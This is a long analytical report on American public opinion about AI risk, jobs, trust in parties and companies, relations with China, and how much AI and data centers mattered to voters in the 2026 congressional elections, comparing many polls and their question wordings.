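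Democrats are now much more likely than Republicans to say AI is being developed too quickly. In the July YouGov poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans said so, compared with 76 and 54 percent in the AP-NORC poll in late September. The polls differ in method, so the widening of the gap from 12 points to 22 may be partly an artifact. But Trump called the warnings a hoax between the two polls, and leading Democrats had endorsed them. Some voters may have taken their view from the politicians they already supported.

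That can't be the whole explanation, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans before either party's leaders had said much about extinction. In February and March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because they distrust the executives who sell it and the president who champions it. If so, their growing fear would give Democratic candidates little extra support, because most of them already vote Democratic. It could matter more in the Democratic primary.

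The age pattern has changed even more. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29 percent in December 2022 to 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026. Among adults aged 50 to 64, it peaked at 59 percent in 2023 and has since dropped to 47 percent. These opposite changes have offset each other, so the national figure has stayed flat since 2023. Gallup also found growing concern among adults under 30, with the share saying AI did more harm than good rising from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Young adults vote at lower rates than older adults, so their shift matters less in an election than in a poll of all adults.

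### General unease and belief in catastrophe

Unease about AI and fear of extinction are different attitudes, and in 2023 they were common among different groups. Americans under 30 were the least uneasy age group in Pew's series. Yet in an April YouGov survey of 1,000 citizens, 60 percent of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of people 65 and older. People who often used AI tools were also more concerned about extinction (63 percent) than people who never used them (37 percent). Familiarity with chatbots evidently does not dispel the fear, though frequent users are more hopeful about AI's effect on society.

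Being concerned about a possibility is also not the same as expecting it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned. Polls that ask how likely catastrophe is have produced a wide range of answers:

| Date and respondents | Belief | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, 1,000 citizens | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| October 2025, 1,770 adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
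| October 2025, same adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control | 63% |
| May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The October 2025 figures come from a poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and have circulated widely, for instance in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). They should be discounted somewhat, because many respondents seem willing to call almost any vivid prediction about AI "somewhat likely." In that poll, 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced to control, and 61 percent thought the same of AI improving but never surpassing human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least 24 percent must therefore have thought both outcomes likely, which is odd, though not strictly contradictory. When YouGov asked five months later how likely AI was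 to become more intelligent than people, 54 percent said it was likely or had already happened.

The 27 percent figure in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) is probably closer to the share of voters who hold that belief with some conviction, but nearly all of them ranked other issues higher. Jain, who directs political data at the online magazine The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Opinion could then move fast, as Jain says it did against Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

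Fewer people choose AI when they have to pick among dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Of these, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic, 22 percent an asteroid, and 16 percent robots or AI. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (18 to 12 percent), perhaps because so many Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change. Two months earlier, 43 percent had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

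Pollsters rarely measure how many people bring up catastrophe unprompted. The closest example is a British study in which YouGov used an AI interviewer to collect people's views in their own words. Misuse and online harms, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes, came up in 32 percent of the interviews, and ethics, fairness and social impact came up in 26 percent. Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

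### Worry about jobs

Far more Americans worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing human extinction. In the spring 2026 YouGov survey, 76 percent of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 45 percent of all respondents were "very" concerned. For AI ending the human race, 45 percent were concerned and 18 percent of all respondents were "very" concerned.

Pessimism about jobs has also risen faster, and in several series at once:

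- Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rising from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.
- Gallup recorded an increase from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026 in the share expecting fewer American jobs within ten years.
- Pew Research Center asked about the next twenty years and got 64 percent in 2024 and 71 percent in 2026.

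Yet the share of employed Americans concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI has barely changed. According to YouGov, it was 35 percent in July 2023 and 36 percent in spring 2026. People may still vote out of fear for the country's workers even if they aren't afraid for themselves, much as they judge a president on the national economy rather than their own finances.

### Whom people trust

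Neither party has an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters interviewed by NBC News in March did not trust either party to deal with AI adequately. In the model described earlier, AI adds almost nothing to either party's competence score, which leaves an opening for a candidate who can build a reputation on the subject.

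Fox News (2026) also shows the parties close together on AI. In its April poll of 1,001 registered voters, Democrats led on the issue by 51 to 46 percent, which leaves only about 3 percent who could have rejected both parties. The two polls differ only on how much confidence voters have in the party they prefer, and AP-NORC is surely the better guide to that because its question explicitly allowed people to reject both.

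Trump's ratings on AI are poor. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved. In a web panel of 1,007 likely voters questioned the same month, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were unsure. The difference is almost entirely in how many people gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, about 68 percent disapproved in the first poll and 73 percent in the second.

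Part of this is general disapproval of Trump. In June, AIPI (2026), an advocacy institute that favors stricter AI policy, found that 40 percent approved of his performance as president and 57 percent disapproved. His rating on AI is perhaps nine or ten points lower, so some of his supporters are unhappy with him on AI. It is unclear whether they would desert a Republican nominee over it.

Public trust in AI companies is also low. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in their leaders. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, this share fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year. A candidate who attacks AI executives runs little risk with the general public, though the executives can respond by spending money against that candidate.

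### How much the answers depend on the question

Some of these findings are more robust than critics of AI polling assume. When YouGov first asked about extinction by AI, in April 2023, 46 percent of respondents were concerned. Critics complained that an earlier question in the survey had frightened people by mentioning "profound risks to society." YouGov ran a second survey that month without that prompt, listed AI with eight other dangers, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share concerned was again 46 percent.

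The same two surveys also asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and here the results differed:

| Question about the same six-month pause | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, citing the technology leaders who had called for a pause | 69% | 13% |
| Second survey, same wording | 61% | 19% |
| Second survey, with the critics' arguments added | 60% | 20% |
| Second survey, no arguments at all | 57% | 22% |

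Support was 69 percent in the first survey and 57 to 61 percent in the second, depending on the wording. The second survey assigned its three wordings at random to groups of about 330 people, and the 4-point difference between them could be due to chance. The larger drop, from 69 to 61 percent, occurred with identical wording and may reflect news of the open letter, differences in the sample or the preceding questions.

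Support for a pause in AI development depends on which answers a poll offers. When people are asked only whether they support or oppose a pause, a majority supports it. When the choices include slowing down or adding safeguards, the share choosing a halt falls to 30 percent or less, as in Quinnipiac's poll and in Lehane's for OpenAI. People who back a pause in a yes-or-no question often seem to mean that they want more caution. Offering only two options can also simplify opinion. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), which did this, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

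Offering a "not sure" option also affects the result. Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 28 points more than YouGov's 45 percent in the spring. But 18 percent of YouGov's sample said they were not sure, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's figure to about 54 percent. Much of the remaining gap may come from the wording, because more things could "potentially threaten" survival than could end the human race. Some of it may reflect a real rise in concern after the September news, but these two polls aren't enough to show how much.

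The type of survey panel seems to make little difference on this subject, despite a common worry that people who volunteer for opt-in web panels may differ from everyone else. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and the AP-NORC Center recruits its panel by random sampling, yet they got 63 and 64 percent on the speed of AI within about two months of each other.

A sponsor with a stake in the result can influence a survey by choosing its questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. The institute announced that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is compatible with Lehane's polling for OpenAI, which found a majority for stronger safeguards. Someone who wants AI to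 go ahead safely can choose "wait until it is proven safe" in one survey and "stronger safeguards" in the other, so both sponsors can claim that person's support.

### Other countries

Unease about AI also jumped outside the United States in 2023. The polling company Ipsos has asked adults in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39 percent agreed in its 2022 report, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2024, so the timing roughly matches that of the rise Pew found.

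Ipsos also asks whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Stanford University's AI Index has compared the answers over time. The average share who said yes rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024. It rose 10 points in Germany and France, 8 in Britain and Canada, and only 4 in the United States, to 39 percent, among the lowest in the survey. In China it was 83 percent. The Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which probably makes opinion there look somewhat more favorable than it is, but hardly by enough to explain the 44-point gap with the United States. Both questions concern everyday products, so they measure general unease rather than fear of catastrophe.

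## What voters want from relations with China

Americans' opinion of China fell steeply after 2018 and has partly recovered since 2023. Most still view China unfavorably, but in 2025, for the first time in six years, a majority preferred cooperating with it to containing it. On AI, many voters want both strict safety rules and an American lead, and poll results depend heavily on whether the question makes them choose between the two.

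### Views of China since 2018

Gallup found that 53 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of China in February 2018. That share fell to 41 percent a year later and to a record low of 15 percent by 2023. The decline began before the pandemic, which made it worse. From 2018 to 2023, the share naming China as the greatest enemy of the United States rose from 11 to 50 percent. Favorable opinion had risen to 34 percent by February 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026).

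*Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) traces a similar fall and recovery in Pew's surveys back to 2005. Pew also asks whether people see China, on balance, as a partner, a competitor or an enemy. In January 2026, 28 percent said enemy, down from 42 percent in 2024, while 60 percent said competitor and 10 percent said partner (Pew Research Center, 2026).

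The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, asks Americans to choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and actively limiting the growth of its power. In July 2025, 53 percent chose cooperation and 44 percent chose limits, according to the council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025).

| Year | Gallup: favorable | Silver and Clancy: favorable | Silver and Clancy: China is an enemy | Chicago Council on Global Affairs: prefer cooperation |
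|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53% | 38% (phone) | | |
| 2019 | 41% | 26% (phone) | | |
| 2020 | 33% | 19% | | |
| 2021 | 20% | 21% | 34% | |
| 2022 | 20% | 16% | 35% (Jan.), 25% (spring) | |
| 2023 | 15% | 14% | 38% | |
| 2024 | 20% | 16% | 42% | 40% |
| 2025 | 29% | 21% | 33% | 53% |
| 2026 | 34% | 27% | 28% | |

The drop in Pew's figures from 2019 to 2020 in the table comes from a change of method. In March 2020 Pew asked the question both by phone and on its web panel, and 27 percent of phone respondents still gave a favorable answer.

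Democrats account for most of the recent improvement in views of China. The share of them with a favorable view rose 8 points in a year to 34 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 16 to 18 percent. Asked to choose between cooperation and limits, 66 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 33 percent of Republicans preferred cooperation, the widest party gap since the Council first asked in 2006. The Council suggests that Democrats who accepted competition with China under Biden may dislike Trump's version of it, particularly the tariffs. If so, some of their support for cooperation comes from opposition to Trump and could fade under a Democratic president.

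Views of China also vary by age. Jin and Kafura report in *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* that 59 percent of Americans born from 1997 on favored cooperation, compared with 48 percent of baby boomers. Among Republicans, 55 percent of those 50 and older call China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of those under 50. Older people vote at higher rates, so a Republican primary electorate is probably more hostile to China than Republicans in general. Accusing a candidate of being soft on China would probably do much less damage in a Democratic primary.

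Little of this concerns AI directly. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 56 percent of Americans called China's growing economic power a greater threat than its military power. People who want lower tariffs and cheaper imports have a reason to choose "cooperation" even if they have never considered a treaty on superintelligence.

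### How much voters care about leading in AI

In the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, slightly under half of adults said competing with China was extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so. About 8 in 10 adults said the same about keeping AI under human control. Respondents did not have to choose between the two goals, so the gap is good evidence that competing with China matters less to them.

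Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives a similar figure. In June, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important, by 54 to 34 percent. The age gap was larger, as 56 percent of people 65 and older gave one of those two answers, compared with 26 percent of people under 30.

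RAND, a policy research institute, concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. It also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. These findings are more encouraging than Pew's for politicians who talk about a race. The difference may mostly depend on which answers count as considering leadership important, since 77 percent of Pew's respondents considered it at least somewhat important.

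In Pew's survey, 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was, 18 percent thought they were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. A candidate who warns that a pause would throw away America's lead is therefore appealing to a belief that few Americans hold. Voters who don't think the United States is ahead might still respond to a call to catch up.

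### Safety at the cost of falling behind

Several pollsters have asked voters to choose between strict AI rules and staying ahead of China.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China." More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff.

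Politico's *Poll* from May 2026 asked whether to prioritize safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, or to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump's voters, supporters of his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement split evenly, while a majority of the others chose safety.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to a September Politico survey saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet the same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk.

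| Poll and respondents | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025, registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose careful development |
| Swartz, April 2026, registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority in favor |
| Politico, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | Safety even if China develops faster, or speed with fewer safeguards | 42% for each |
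| Politico, May 2026, other Trump voters | Same choice | 54% chose safety |
| Goddard, September 2026, Americans | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of destruction | Split |

Answers seem to be less lopsided when a question states the downside of caution more plainly. Someone could pick careful development in the Fox News poll that Balara reported and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Politico's September question left no room for that assumption, and respondents were divided even though the stated reason for slowing down was human survival. The polls sampled different groups, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the 8 in 10 figure is a poor guide to how voters would respond after an opponent had explained the downsides.

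Polls sponsored by interested groups need the same care. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens. Voters may favor guardrails more than leading China in technology and still want both.

Many voters want both strict AI rules and a lead over China. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority wanted to keep the lead in AI and slow China's progress. A 2024 poll reported by TIME found that 63 percent of voters wanted to ban the export of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14 percent disagreed. A candidate can promise strict safety rules and strict export controls without going against most voters'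 wishes, though Beijing may be less willing to negotiate with a government that is trying to hold it back.

### Support for an agreement with Beijing

None of the trade-off questions includes the option treaty supporters propose, in which both countries slow down together. Voters who reject a unilateral pause might support a mutual one if they believed inspectors could catch cheating. Pollsters have rarely asked about this directly. A question about pausing only if China does would be more useful than another question about whether AI is moving too fast.

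The closest thing to a direct test dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and a third read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A fourth read the same warning about war, along with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

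Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race." The other was that it should make a serious effort to cooperate with China against the dangers of such a race, even if that means giving up some American advantages.

On average, people leaned toward agreeing with both cooperation and military investment. Among those who read the warning about war, which included a quotation from Elon Musk, support was clearly higher for cooperation. In the other groups, including the one that read the case for staying ahead, support for the two policies was about equal. This is mildly good news for advocates of cooperation, because the statement describing it admitted a drawback and the nationalist argument did not eliminate support for it.

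However, the survey is weak evidence about a campaign today. Each group read only one argument, whereas voters would hear a proposal and then an attack on it. The survey also took place years before most people had used a chatbot, and when 53 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of China, a level not seen since. Its examples of cooperation were collaboration between research labs and common standards, which are much easier to accept than a verified cap on AI training.

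In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg offer newer evidence on international rules in general. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between invented regulatory proposals instead of candidates. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, control by government or by companies, and national or international regulation. Across all seven countries, emphasizing safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Favoring international over national rules raised it by only about a quarter as much.

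American respondents strongly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. This suggests that a US candidate would attract more voters by promising safety than by promising a treaty. But the proposals did not mention China as a partner, or that national rules would leave other countries free to race ahead.

### Opinion in China and allied countries

In the same experiment, British, German, Brazilian, Indian and South African respondents preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, were the two countries whose publics showed no preference for international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg think this reflects the two countries' competitive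 positions, which is plausible, since leading countries have more to lose from shared limits.

The Chinese public is wary of the United States but open to working with it. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in spring 2025 that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend (*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*). Yet 61 percent of Chinese and 60 percent of Americans chose cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*).

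Fear of extinction from AI may be weaker in China. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction. Those students are not representative of the country, and people in China may be guarded about political questions. China's leaders also do not face competitive national elections, so the public can't vote them out for making or rejecting a deal.

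### Whether support would survive a campaign

Treaty supporters can read this evidence as showing that the race argument persuades few voters and that politicians are wrong to fear attacks based on it. Most Americans prefer cooperation with China, fewer than half think competing with it on AI is highly important, and majorities choose safety even when a pollster warns that China may take the lead. Young adults, who worry most about how fast AI is advancing, are also the least hostile to China.

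Skeptics can reply that support for cooperation is shallow and would collapse under attack advertising. Opinion on China has changed quickly before and could change again during a campaign. The share of Americans with a favorable view of China in Gallup's polling fell from 72 to 34 percent within six months in 1989, after the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. The share calling China an enemy dropped 10 points between January and spring 2022, then rose 13 points in a year. Democrats' support for banning sales of sensitive technology to China fell from 78 to 56 percent between 2024 and 2025.

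Much of the support for cooperation is also conditional. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs offered a mix of cooperation and limits as appropriate as a third option in 2024, 55 percent chose it, including majorities of both parties and of independents. YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations* found that 35 percent wanted a closer relationship and 15 percent a more distant one, while the other half chose neither. Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026) interprets the softer mood as a pragmatic recognition that Americans have to engage with a rival to beat it.

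The skeptics are probably right that these opinions are loosely held, but the race argument would not necessarily win. Opinions have swung in both directions, and the one experiment on AI found little benefit from a nationalist message. That argument would probably work best against a candidate who wants the United States to pause alone, since Americans are already split on falling behind. Against a candidate who wants both countries to stop, an opponent would have to persuade voters that China would cheat. That may not be hard, since 78 percent of Americans in Jin and Kafura's data believe China wants to become the dominant world leader, as do 65 percent of the youngest adults.

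## Where AI and relations with China rank among voters' priorities

In polls on the November 2026 US congressional elections, between 1 and 3 percent of respondents chose AI or data centers when they had to name a single issue that mattered to them. In an exit poll that asked about each issue separately, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The main results gave no separate figure for relations with China, though some had one for foreign policy. Because the elections were for Congress, these results are only indirect evidence of how voters choose a president.

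### Four ways of asking

Pollsters measure an issue's importance in four main ways, and the method largely determines how important the issue looks.

An open question, like the one RePass used, lets people answer in their own words, but coders can misclassify the answers when sorting them into categories. If someone says "my electric bill" while thinking of a new data center, the coder will probably file the answer under prices. People also tend to answer open questions with current problems, so they are less likely to name a distant danger, even if they take it seriously.

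Other pollsters ask voters to choose one issue from a list. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 28 percent of likely voters chose threats to democracy, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent health care, leaving about 16 percent for everything else. The result depends on how the pollster divides the list, since supporters of an issue that appears as two items will be split between them.

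*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) describes a Pew poll that gave registered voters a list of issues and asked how important each was to their vote. When people rate issues separately, they don't have to choose between them, so they can rate everything highly, and many do. The labels on the scale also matter. In October, 84 percent of registered voters told Pew the economy was "very important," while 50 percent told Gallup it was "extremely important." *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports both figures as "extremely important," which makes the two polls seem to contradict each other.

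*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, includes a March 2026 poll question that asked people to choose between two goals. Of 6,594 people, 58 percent wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 20 percent wanted it to prioritize incentives for American companies to outcompete the rest of the world. The wording favored the first option, because the second also mentioned companies profiting while they eliminated jobs. The question also measures which goal people prefer, not how important either goal is to them.

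### The 2026 results side by side

The largest survey, the AP Voter Poll, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares it with the NBC News exit poll and an OpenAI-funded survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a separate NBC News poll from October. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's figures, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports October polls by AP-NORC and Gallup. The lowest figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose chief executive, Brent Buchanan, announced it at a Newsweek event a week after the election (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

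| What people were asked | Poll | Respondents | AI or data centers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | Not stated | AI: 1%, last | |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | Voters | AI data centers: 3% | Cost of living came first |
| The most important issue in their vote | TrueDot, Oct. 29 | 1,952 registered voters | Data centers: 3%, 14th of 15 | |
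| Whether an issue was "crucial" | AP Voter Poll, November | About 80,000 voters | AI data centers: about 25% | Corruption and cost of living were well ahead |
| Whether an issue was "extremely important" | Gallup, Oct. 1–19 | Registered voters | Data center construction: 30% | Economy and health care: 50% each |
| Whether an issue was among the most important | AP-NORC, Oct. 8–12 | 1,119 adults | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
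| Whether an issue was a crucial or major factor | NBC News exit poll, Nov. 3 | Voters | AI and data centers: 56% | Government corruption: 90% |
| Whether an issue was "very important" | Pew, Sept. 28–Oct. 4 | 3,917 registered voters | | Economy: 84%, foreign policy: 57% |

Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but did not give the sample or the exact question. Reuters/Ipsos found that 42 percent called limits on data centers very important or most important. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48 percent of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults just before the election.

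The polls agree more than AI's range of 1 to 56 percent suggests. AI or data centers always got 3 percent or less when people could choose only one issue, and 25 percent or more when they could endorse several. TrueDot's client had an interest in a low number, but NBC's October poll also found 3 percent.

The subject also varies by row. Some pollsters asked about AI, others about data centers, and the exit poll combined the two. None of these questions mentioned extinction or loss of control. A voter who feared superintelligence but had no view on data centers could have expressed that fear to AP-NORC or Cygnal but would have had trouble answering Gallup. The table therefore doesn't measure how much existential risk matters to voters. The AP-NORC figure of 35 percent is the closest to an upper limit, and it includes everyone thinking about jobs, deepfakes or their children's chatbots.

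### How 56 percent and 1 percent can both be accurate

The reported 56 percent who "cited AI in their vote" come from the NBC News exit poll. According to Lundry, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33 percent called them a major one. News coverage then simplified the finding. A headline repeated in *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), left out data centers, while Reason left out AI and reported that a majority considered data centers a top issue.

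CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections and both reported in 2026 that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community.

In a question like NBC's, voters can call every issue a major factor, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent, which can't happen when only one answer is allowed. In the same exit poll, 90 percent said that government corruption was a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Including the 56 percent for AI and data centers, the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

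Suppose a voter is struggling with her rent, thinks Congress is corrupt, wants the war to end and is angry about a data center planned near her home. She could truthfully tell NBC that all four were major factors in her vote and tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove it. She would then be among the 56 percent who called AI and data centers a major factor, but not among the 1 percent who put them first. If the polls describe the same electorate, at least 53 of every 100 voters considered AI and data centers a major factor and put something else first.

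The 56 percent is probably too high, because people tend to agree that an issue influenced them once a pollster brings it up. TrueDot tested this by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with people who said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. With nearly a thousand people in each half, the 24-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's sponsorship of the survey doesn't explain the gap either, though it is a reason for caution about the choice of topics.

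Even the 33 percent may overstate how many votes changed. A Democrat who dislikes data centers and would have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway can truthfully say that the issue influenced the decision. But the 1 percent understates AI's potential to affect elections, because an issue that voters rank fourth can still decide a primary between similar candidates.

Voters also seem more likely to want action on AI than to base their vote on it. In TrueDot's survey, 10 percent picked data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, three times the share who called them the most important issue in their vote. Cygnal's respondents named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on.

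### What outranked AI

The cost of living was the main issue competing with AI and China for voters' attention. CBS News (2026) found that most voters said inflation had been a hardship for them, as they had in 2024. Energy prices rose 20.4 percent in the year to September, according to official figures that Khatib cites. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, and on the eve of the election it led the second issue, jobs and the economy, by 19 points.

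Pew's respondents put the future of democracy second, at 73 percent, followed by health care at 68 percent, education at 62 and immigration at 59. Health care had become more urgent for people who buy their own insurance, because a federal tax credit that 22 million of them had received expired at the end of 2025. The health research organization KFF estimated that people who had received subsidies would pay 114 percent more on average to keep the same plan. Voters can see that increase on their insurance bills and blame someone for it.

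The war in Iran drew much of the attention that might have gone to other foreign issues. In AP-NORC's October poll, 64 percent named it among the most important issues in their vote. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 7 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make ending the war one of its highest priorities, while 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living. Pew found that 63 percent of voters considered Donald Trump a factor in their choice for Congress, and more than two-thirds of those were voting against him.

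An issue's share can fall in a single-choice ranking even if nobody cares about it any less. Between June and July 2026, the share of Emerson's respondents who chose the economy fell from 38 to 27 percent, while the share choosing threats to democracy rose from 18 to 28 percent. Most of the voters behind that drop probably still worried about money but had become more worried about something else. AI competes with other issues in the same way, so its 3 percent in October partly reflects voters' concern that year about a war, rising prices and an unpopular president.

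### Where China fits

Of the registered voters Pew surveyed, 57 percent called foreign policy very important to their vote, the lowest share among the six issues for which Kiley and colleagues give an overall figure. That is a rough upper limit on the share who would say the same of relations with China, since few people would consider those relations very important but foreign policy less so. The actual share is probably a good deal lower, because many respondents must have been thinking of Iran.

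Answers to other questions also suggest that voters rank rivalry abroad below problems at home. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research asked 6,265 people which kind of change they most wanted to see in America. Most (65 percent) chose changes related to basic economic needs, such as health care and grocery prices. Another 27 percent chose changes to the kind of country America is, with examples that included improving its global position, protecting rights and limiting the government's use of force. Trump voters chose the economic option more often than Harris voters (71 to 59 percent), although Republicans are more likely to say that leading in AI is important.

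A presidential candidate who proposes an AI agreement with China is therefore combining two subjects that most voters rank low. This limits the votes the proposal can win, but it may also limit the votes it loses, since an opponent's charge of weakness toward Beijing also has to compete with grocery prices for voters' attention. However, foreign policy can quickly become a higher priority during a crisis, and a confrontation over Taiwan in an election year would change what both candidates stand to gain or lose.

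### Whether worry about AI is really worry about money

Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, from a system that already favors the rich and is now using new technology against everyone else. If so, rankings that list AI separately miss much of its influence, because people who are afraid of losing their jobs to AI will choose "the economy."

There is good evidence that voters' worries about data centers are partly about prices. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each and water use at 13 percent. A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Lundry concludes that 2026 was an affordability election and that data centers were the part of it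 people could see and vote against, as many did in local referendums. Reason calls it a data center election but gives much the same explanation, that anger over the buildings feeds a broader anger over prices.

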